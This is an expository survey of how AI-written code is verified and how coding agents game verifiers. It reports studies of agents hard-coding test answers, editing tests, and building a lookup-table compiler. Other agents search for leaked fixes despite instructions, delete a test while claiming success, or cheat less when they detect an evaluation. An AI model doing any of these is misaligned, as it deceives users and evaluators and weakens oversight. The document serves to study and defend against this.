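A verifier written by an agent also needs to be checked. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from CodeT's) presents about 800,000 training tasks built from changes to open-source projects. For each task, an agent writes a script that decides whether a patch solves the problem. An obvious check is whether the script fails on the old code and succeeds on the developers' fixed code.

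This check is weak because it covers only two versions of the program, and a script can tell them apart without running either. For the Django password task described earlier, one line would be enough:

```bash
grep -q "str(passwd)" client.py
```

The script uses `grep` to search a file for the text `str(passwd)`, which the developers' fix added, so it fails on the old code and succeeds on the fixed code. But it would also accept a patch that has this text only in a comment, and reject one that correctly converts the password another way.

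The SWE-Universe team therefore uses a language model as a detector. It reads each script while the agent is still working and rejects scripts that search the source code instead of running it. The agent then has to write another. The team measured the difference this makes on 320 changes in many programming languages:

| Model writing the scripts | Script tells old code from fixed code | Detector also accepts it |
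|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3 | 82.5% | 78.4% |

The detector rejected about 12% of the Claude Sonnet 4 scripts that had passed the simple check. Applying it also reversed the ranking of the three models. Qwen-Next-80A3 had the smallest gap, probably because the team had trained it on successful examples that excluded such scripts. The team also reports that success rose from 82.6% to 94% on another set of changes, but it attributes that gain to letting the agent revise scripts that failed the simple check.

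The detector is not designed to catch scripts that run the code but check too little of the result. Some of the finished tasks also had tests that did not match the task descriptions, and the team built another model judge to find these.

### How well models judge code

A model judge has to understand what the code really does. Consider this function, which should report whether any two strings in a list have the same length:

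```python
def has_equal_lengths(words):
    for first, second in zip(words, words):
        if len(first) == len(second):
            return True
    return False
```

The call `zip(words, words)` pairs each string with itself, so the function returns True for every non-empty list. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) give an equivalent example of a "counterfeit", their term for a wrong program that a model wrote and that passes a weak check. They collected counterfeits from CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder on three sets of tasks. On HumanEval, they kept wrong programs that passed at least 10% of the extended tests. On LeetCode, a set of practice problems for job interviews, they kept programs that finished in time but gave a wrong answer. On the third set, which tests knowledge of Python libraries, a wrong program only had to be short and syntactically valid.

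The models judged equal numbers of correct programs and counterfeits, so random guessing would be right half the time. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time and tended to accept counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time.

Gu and colleagues also showed the models a program without its task description and asked what the program would return for a given input. For counterfeits, models other than GPT-4 often gave the answer a correct program would have returned. They seem to have guessed what the code was meant to do instead of following it step by step.

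When Gu and colleagues told the models only that a program was wrong, repairing it was usually less likely to succeed than writing a new one. Repairs succeeded more often than new programs on only 14 of 82 HumanEval problems for CodeLlama and 5 of 46 LeetCode problems for DeepSeek-Coder.

The judges were no worse at judging their own programs than other models' programs. A counterfeit from one model is therefore about as hard for other models to detect as for the model that wrote it, so using a different model as the judge does not guarantee independent errors.

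These results are now old, and newer ones vary widely. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini had 23% false positives and 16% false negatives. The judge in *DevBench* (2026) rated code without running it and scored plausible-looking but faulty code too high. By contrast, Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that judges often rejected correct programs, especially when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix.

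Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated that experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs labeled correct, compared with 60.7% in the original study. But many labels were doubtful. The released code for one benchmark, MBPP, defined its tests but never ran them, and some programs labeled correct had real faults. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs and accepted 0.8% of wrong ones. When asked only for a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of wrong ones.

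A judge with the last pair of error rates would be much better than the test suite in the earlier examples, which had an f of 10%. On a hard task where 1% of programs are correct, the success formula gives a ceiling of 49%, compared with 9% for the test suite. However, Farrag's judges reviewed short programs with planted bugs. A generator's own bugs may be harder for a similar model to find, so the 1% error rate may not apply to them.

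False rejections also remain a problem for some current models. Farrag describes a 2026 benchmark of hardware designs, RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

### When more votes lower precision

Asking an unreliable judge several times and taking the majority verdict works well if the errors are random and independent. But if the judge accepts a particular wrong answer most of the time, a majority vote will almost certainly accept it too.

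Iyengar derives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the probabilities that a single vote accepts a correct answer and a wrong answer, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same probabilities for a majority of k votes. Additional votes lower the precision that a long search can reach if, and only if,

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

They do harm when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances, which follows from the odds formula for precision.

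Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. It always accepts 36 of the correct answers and never accepts the other four. Of the 60 wrong answers, 36 are persuasive, and the judge accepts each of these 75% of the time. It accepts each of the other 24 wrong answers 5% of the time.

| Votes per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
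| 1 | 36 | 28.2 | 56% |
| 3 | 36 | 30.5 | 54% |
| Very many | 36 | 36 | 50% |

The votes eliminate the 24 unpersuasive answers, which the judge rarely accepted anyway, but the 36 persuasive ones go from usually passing to always passing.

A higher f does not always lower precision, however. Suppose instead that the judge accepts each of the 40 correct answers 60% of the time. With very many votes, the number of accepted correct answers rises from 24 to 40, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers pass.

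Iyengar measured both kinds of outcome with eight model judges, picking one at random for each vote. None of the tasks involved code. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using nine votes instead of one multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges.

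On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the verifier accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones when it used nine votes. With 64 sampled answers per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. A team therefore has to measure the acceptance rates T and F on its own tasks before it adds more votes.

### Combining many weak verifiers

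The strongest argument for using several verifiers is that they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that combines the verdicts of many judges and reward models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

Weaver used 33 verifiers to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question in four sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, the first answer was correct 68.4% of the time, and the most common answer 72.2%. Weaver's choice was correct 87.7% of the time, not far below the coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct answer) of 91.9%. It was also slightly more accurate than a single answer from OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model than Llama 3.3 70B.

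Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data, which it uses for overall statistics such as the share of correct answers. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifier accepts answers and how often each pair of verifiers agrees. Weaver assumes that once we know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's verdict gives no further information about another's. The method works because, under this assumption, accurate verifiers agree more often than inaccurate ones.

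In a small example, two verifiers check the same 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Each accepts 90 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and their verdicts on the correct answers are independent. A user keeps only the answers that both accept.

| | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Two, with independent errors on wrong answers | 81 | 4 | 95% |
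| Two that accept the same wrong answers | 81 | 20 | 80% |

In the last row, the second verifier makes the result slightly worse, because it removes correct answers but no wrong ones.

The method of estimating accuracy would not reveal this. Each verifier accepts 110 of the 200 answers, and both accept 101. If we assume that the verifiers are equally accurate and make independent errors, these numbers fit a pair that each accept all the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. We would then expect 99% of the answers that both accept to be correct, but only 80% are.

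The assumption is never exactly true, but Weaver can still be useful if the verifiers are different enough. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers improved results by up to 8.5 percentage points over the best single one, but the gains shrank as they added more. They attribute the shrinking gains to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

Weaver's success also varies between tasks. When Iyengar used released Weaver scores to choose among answers from an earlier Llama model, the top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when model judges chose. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when answers were accepted on a single judge's vote.

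## Agents that revise code until visible tests pass

When a program fails its tests, a coding agent usually reads the error messages, edits the program and runs the tests again, sometimes hundreds of times. This often works better than generating a new program from scratch, because an error message can show the agent what it misunderstood. But the message also reveals details of the test, so later attempts can fit the test instead of the specification.

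### What a failure message gives away

Suppose a shop charges $4 to send a parcel of up to 1 kg, plus $2 for each further kilogram or part of one. An agent must write a function that returns the price, and the visible tests cover parcels of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 5 kg. Its first attempt is `4 + 2 * int(kg)`, where `int` rounds down. The formula is right for 0.5 and 1.5 kg but charges too much for whole-kilogram weights, and the test run stops with "1 kg: expected 4, got 6".

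The right response is to change how the function rounds. But the agent can also add a line for 1 kg and run the tests again, which brings up a similar message about 3 kg, and then one about 5 kg. After three revisions the function is

```python
def postage(kg):
    if kg == 1:
        return 4
    if kg == 3:
        return 8
    if kg == 5:
        return 12
    return 4 + 2 * int(kg)
```

All five tests pass, and a customer with a 2 kg parcel pays $8 instead of $6.

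Nothing leads a generator to single out 3 and 5 kg if it starts from scratch without seeing the tests. But an agent that sees the expected answers can pass any fixed suite of m tests in at most m revisions by hard-coding those answers, however hard the task is.

The success formula for resampling no longer applies, because feedback changes both the solve rate p and the false-positive rate f. On the first attempt at the earlier easy task (p = 20%, f = 10%), 28% of programs pass, and 71% of those are correct. Suppose that after several rounds of feedback p has risen to 40% and f to 60%. Now 76% of programs pass, but only 53% of those are correct, even though the agent is twice as likely to write a correct program. By the odds formula, feedback raises precision only if it multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by more than it multiplies f.

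With a thorough suite, the same loop can produce good software, as it did for JustHTML.

### Four routes to a pass

An agent can get a pass without solving the task in several ways, and held-out tests do not reveal all of them.

| Route | In the postage example | Do held-out tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Subtracts 0.1 kg before rounding down, which gives the right price in all five tests | Yes, if they include a weight such as 1.05 kg |
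| Special-casing | Lists the prices for 1, 3 and 5 kg | Yes, if they include 2 kg |
| Changing the test | Alters the expected prices or interferes with the comparison | Yes, if the agent cannot reach them |
| Finding the answer elsewhere | Copies a correct price function from another program | No |

An overfitted program is an attempt at a general rule that happens to pass the tests, while a special-cased program checks for the specific test inputs. Readers can't always tell the two apart from the code, because some real rules are lists of exceptions. Someone reading the postage function without the shop's price list could mistake the three odd lines for a special offer.

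When an agent copies the answer, the program may work well, and a user who only wanted working code might not mind. But copying undermines the evaluation, because a benchmark score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on a new problem, where there is no finished answer to copy.

### Thirty programs with two test suites each

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026; not the SusVibes team) measured how misleading visible tests are when agents write large programs from scratch. Its 30 tasks range in size from a JSON parser, with a 1,500-line reference solution, to an operating-system kernel, with a 110,000-line one. For each task, the agent receives a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of a single feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combine these features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group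 rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Each reference solution passes both suites, so a gap of zero is possible.

The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to continue from. Visible scores ended close to 100% in most settings, but Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three of the outer program's strategies.

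Stronger models did about as well as weaker ones on the visible tests but much better on the held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. Someone who replaces a strong model with a cheaper one may therefore see no change in the visible test results while the software gets worse.

Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with solutions over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and some short programs also had features that were hard to combine.

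More revision did not reliably help. The typical gap never reached zero, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The worst gaps often grew too. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to SpecBench, found a stronger effect on 43 tasks in which agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The agents could measure the speed of each piece on its own, while the held-out measure was how fast a whole model trained when using it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a held-out improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100. Some of these cases may not involve gaming, since speeding up one part does not always make the whole measurably faster.

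Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking, which is too broad. The held-out tests are harder, so an agent of limited ability would have a gap even if it did not exploit the visible tests. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a second table. Such failures are closer to the overfitting that Smith and colleagues saw in program repair than to cheating.

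In one exceptional case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up each input in the table and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program selected the table version because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

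Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points. On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely moved, perhaps because the agents could not get the features to work together even when visible tests checked for this.

### The C compiler that parallel agents built

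In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a much more serious C compiler, which can compile the Linux kernel. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in parallel, largely without supervision. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He stresses that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because the agents will solve whatever problem it defines, even if that is the wrong problem.

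The agents developed the compiler against GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs, and it passes all of them. Zhao and colleagues, who describe the compiler as the product of continuous human supervision, later ran it on SpecBench, where it passed 97.8% of the visible tests for this task and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. This gap of 14.5 points is far below the median gap of 55 points for the agents that worked on the task under one of the outer programs.

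Nearly all of the roughly 50 failures were among 61 tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. For example, the compiler accepted a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite checks that valid programs produce the right output, so the agents could pass it without making the compiler detect errors.

The 14.5 points understate the problem, because 150 of the 299 tests come from the torture suite and so were not held out in this case. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or two-thirds. The agents did what the tests required, but the tests left out part of the language, so none of this is gaming.

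### Tests that no correct program can pass

A gap in scores cannot separate cheating from failure, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. It changes the tests in tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the specification. In the postage example, the test for 3 kg would expect $9. In a "one-off" task, a single expected value is wrong. In a "conflicting" task, the suite contains both the right value and a wrong one, so no ordinary function can pass. The agent could read and edit the tests, but it was instructed not to change them and to stop and report any that were wrong. It had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each, and any pass counted as cheating.

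OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short and involve a single file. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing and programs that returned different outputs for the same input on different calls.

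On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more, which seems to contradict SpecBench. The results differ because a SpecBench task has a correct solution, which a stronger model is more likely to find, while on an impossible task greater ability can only help an agent find a way around the test. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so ability is not the only factor.

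The experiment also isolates the effect of feedback. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt asked for a function that follows the specification and passes all tests, which is impossible, so an agent that passed the tests had still followed one of its two instructions. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked only for a function that follows the specification. Wording made less difference on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating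 rate from 54% to 66%.

Some models cheated less when they could end the task by asking for a person to step in. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped the agents from editing tests, but not from special-casing them.

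These models are now old. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar experiment on newer ones, with 120 attempts per model at impossible coding tasks.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

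The two Claude models reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash never edited the test file but rewrote the program to match the contradictory test. An agent that discloses such a change has arguably left the decision to the user, but GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed the change in fewer than a fifth of cases. Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does, since GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas.

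### Shortcuts that spread between agents

An agent in a team can learn about the verifier from its teammates' work as well as from failure messages. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing another agent's submission. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

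Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, which suggests simple imitation rather than a sensible inference about what the verifier accepts. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to look at, 70% of agents who had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

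For a project with many parallel agents, like the C compiler, this means attempts are not independent. One shortcut in the shared code can raise the false-positive rate for the whole team.

### Looking for the answer

METR's June 2025 report was an early record of this behavior in frontier models. Some models found leaked solutions among a task's files or copied the grader's answers. Zhong and colleagues recount that o3 interfered with how a scoring program measured time so that its own code appeared fast.

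A year later, METR (2026) found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not give a reliable figure for the model's ability. METR measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to more than a year of round-the-clock work.

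Agents sometimes look up answers even when explicitly told not to. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had internet access and instructions not to cheat, a panel of nine model judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly for looking up the original source code. The panel flagged the much weaker GPT-5 mini on 1%.

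Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents search for an answer when none is available. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and were not in the public benchmarks. Nine models each tried every task three times. They could read the code and propose a fix, but Gui had blocked the network and removed all later versions of the project from the machine.

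On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model searched for the official fix. The two exceptions were among the easiest tasks, such as correcting a malformed email address in a comment. The agents searched the project's history, then the storage beneath it, and then the rest of the machine. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project. It searched, found nothing, and then did the task itself. A GLM model recalled that an official fix existed, tried and failed to download it, and then worked out a fix from the code.

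Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts, apart from one search that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Gui did not test any GPT models. The totals for the other models may be somewhat too high, because they include actions such as listing installed libraries, which a programmer might do for good reasons. Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked answers, but did not test this explanation.

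This kind of search can succeed when the agent has access to an answer. Gui reports that Cursor, a coding tool company, found that most of one frontier model's successes on a benchmark came from retrieving the official fix. The model's score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

### Real working sessions

Experimenters choose tasks that tempt agents to cheat, so the rates they measure do not show how often agents cheat in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Most came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's staff. A language model judged each session for two kinds of behavior. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a test or review without permission, and "overselling" means giving a false or overconfident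 account of the work. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, or had serious consequences.

| | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of sessions | 1.8% of sessions |
| Transluce | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In one session, the agent had to update a set of tests. It could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test and then reported that it had converted the tests.

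The two collections differ in users, projects and models, and it is unclear from the figures which of these differences matters. Zhang also warns against using this data to compare models, because each model worked on different sessions. The judge's instructions were written mainly to avoid false alarms about severe cases, and the table leaves out milder ones. Even at a rate of 2%, a team whose agents run hundreds of sessions a week would see several cases a week.

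### Lower rates, and agents that notice the test

The newest models from some developers cheat much less in tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published results for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios kept private so that developers cannot train on them. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

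Gray Swan's definition covers much more than passing tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. We can therefore infer little about which model is more honest by comparing one model's 0.8% here with another's 54% on ImpossibleBench. According to METR, cheating rates also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task, as GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% illustrates.

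How two models compare can depend on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%.

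That post also gives a reason to doubt low rates. In one environment designed to tempt agents, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the first sentence of the prompt told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 can also recognize a test without being told, it may take shortcuts less often on benchmarks than in real work.

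The finding comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction, by suggesting that conduct mattered more than the result. But Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2, is consistent with the finding. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that signs inside the model indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

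## Why training on a weak verifier favours gaming it

Gui suspected that coding agents search for official fixes because their training environments leaked answers. Training could have this effect because the model learns from the verifier's verdicts, and a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same verdict as a correct one. Training can therefore reinforce any method that passes the tests.

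### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on accepted samples. A developer has the model write several programs for each task, discards those that fail the verifier, and trains it to make the rest more likely. The developer can then repeat this with the new model. Stroebl and colleagues point out that with an imperfect verifier, some of the programs in this training data are wrong but labeled as correct.

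Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the steps of a common method called GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one task.
2. The verifier gives each program a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
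4. The software adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If three of eight programs pass, GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of about 1.3 and each of the other five about −0.8. If one of the three is a lookup table, it gets the same advantage as the other two. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

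The developer also cannot find the false positives by studying the verdicts afterwards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the complete training record looks the same whether every accepted program is correct or some are wrong. Someone who understands the task can still find errors by reading the programs, because they bring knowledge that the verdicts do not contain.

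### From 1% to 81% in five rounds

Suppose a model hard-codes the expected outputs in 1% of its attempts, and these attempts always pass. In the rest, it tries to solve the task, and 30% of these attempts pass, all with correct programs. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 hard-coded programs and 2,970 correct ones pass, so 3.3% of the accepted programs are hard-coded.

The developer now fine-tunes the model on the accepted programs, collects new samples and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds of hard-coding by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so its share of attempts rises from 1% to 3%, 10%, 27%, 55% and then 81%. Over the five rounds, the pass rate rises from 31% to 86%, while the share of correct attempts falls from 30% to 6%.

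This calculation assumes that the model reproduces the mix of accepted programs exactly and that hard-coding works on every task. Its most important assumption is that honest attempts never get better. This is roughly true if the tasks are new each round and too hard for the model, because a few examples can teach it to hard-code but not to solve the tasks. At the other extreme, the model sees the same tasks again and learns the accepted solutions, so honest attempts always pass after one round and hard-coding stays at 3.3%.

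The table shows some cases in between. In the third and fifth columns, honest attempts pass 30% of the time in the first round, then 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%.

| Rounds of training | Original assumptions | Honest attempts improve | Verifier catches half of the hard-coding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 11% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
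| 4 | 55% | 14% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 81% | 16% | 11% | 0.6% |

Each round of training multiplies the odds of hard-coding, relative to honest attempts, by the pass rate of hard-coding divided by the pass rate of honest attempts. Hard-coding therefore becomes rarer only when it passes less often than honest work. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time, the verifier has to catch more than 70% of the hard-coding to make it rarer.

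Hard-coding spreads faster on harder tasks. If honest attempts pass only 3% of the time, a single round of training raises the share of hard-coded attempts from 1% to 25%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in a study where models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models learned to do this most readily when they had few chances to earn a reward legitimately.

### Random and exploitable errors

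A verifier can make many mistakes without encouraging a model to game it. Suppose its acceptance rates, t for correct programs and f for wrong ones, do not depend on anything else about the program. With a solve rate of p, the average reward is then the pass rate from the success formula:

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (t) and 40% of wrong ones (f). If the model's share of correct answers (p) rises from 30% to 60%, its average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.70. As long as t and f stay fixed and t is greater than f, the model can raise its average reward only by being right more often.

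Rad and colleagues analyze training with random errors of this kind. In their mathematical model, training eventually eliminates wrong answers if t − f is positive, has no effect if it is zero, and makes the language model worse if it is negative. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python tasks with artificial errors in the verdicts, learning changed direction at zero, as predicted. They conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

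Other experiments suggest that this is too optimistic for training of limited length. Gupta and Joshi compare several. In one, reversing the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy only from 76% to 72%, but reversing 30% made Llama-3.1-8B collapse. In another, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives also did more harm than false negatives. With t − f at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

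Real tests accept some kinds of wrong program much more often than others. For example, 60% of a model's wrong programs might crash and never pass, 39% might mishandle a rare input and pass a fifth of the time, and 1% might be lookup tables that always pass. Then f, the share of wrong programs that pass, is 8.8%. If all the wrong programs were lookup tables, f would be 100% with the same tests. The model can therefore increase its reward without being right more often, by replacing wrong programs that usually fail with ones that usually pass.

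Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if it depends on a property of the answer that the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Some false positives in real test suites apparently do not meet this condition. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026; not the Transluce researcher) trained a small model on MBPP's loose original tests. The tests inflated the model's training reward by 8.37 points, but its held-out results showed no corresponding effect.

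### The word "python"

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, directly compared random and exploitable errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because the right answers were known, they could start from a perfect verifier, insert one kind of error at a time and measure true accuracy throughout.

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. But when the verifier accepted every answer that contained a particular word, the outcome depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with the word and mostly kept calculating correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect verifier. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

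To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average.

| | Answers with the phrase are more accurate than average | Less accurate than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
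| Rare at the start | The phrase often spreads and accuracy stalls | The phrase dies out |

The last cell is evidence against a simple reading of the hard-coding example, because hard-coding also starts out rare and produces wrong programs. One likely reason is that honest attempts improved quickly in this experiment. With a perfect verifier, both models went from about 20% to 90% accuracy. Reinforcement learning may also favor rare shortcuts less than repeated fine-tuning does. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, if GRPO rewards several kinds of answer equally, the one most common at the start crowds out the rest. The 81% figure is therefore not a forecast for reinforcement learning in general. The risk of gaming is greatest when the shortcut is already fairly common or the model makes little honest progress.

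In the simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome also depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. Correctness is the pass rate multiplied by precision, so it falls once precision shrinks by a larger factor than the pass rate grows.

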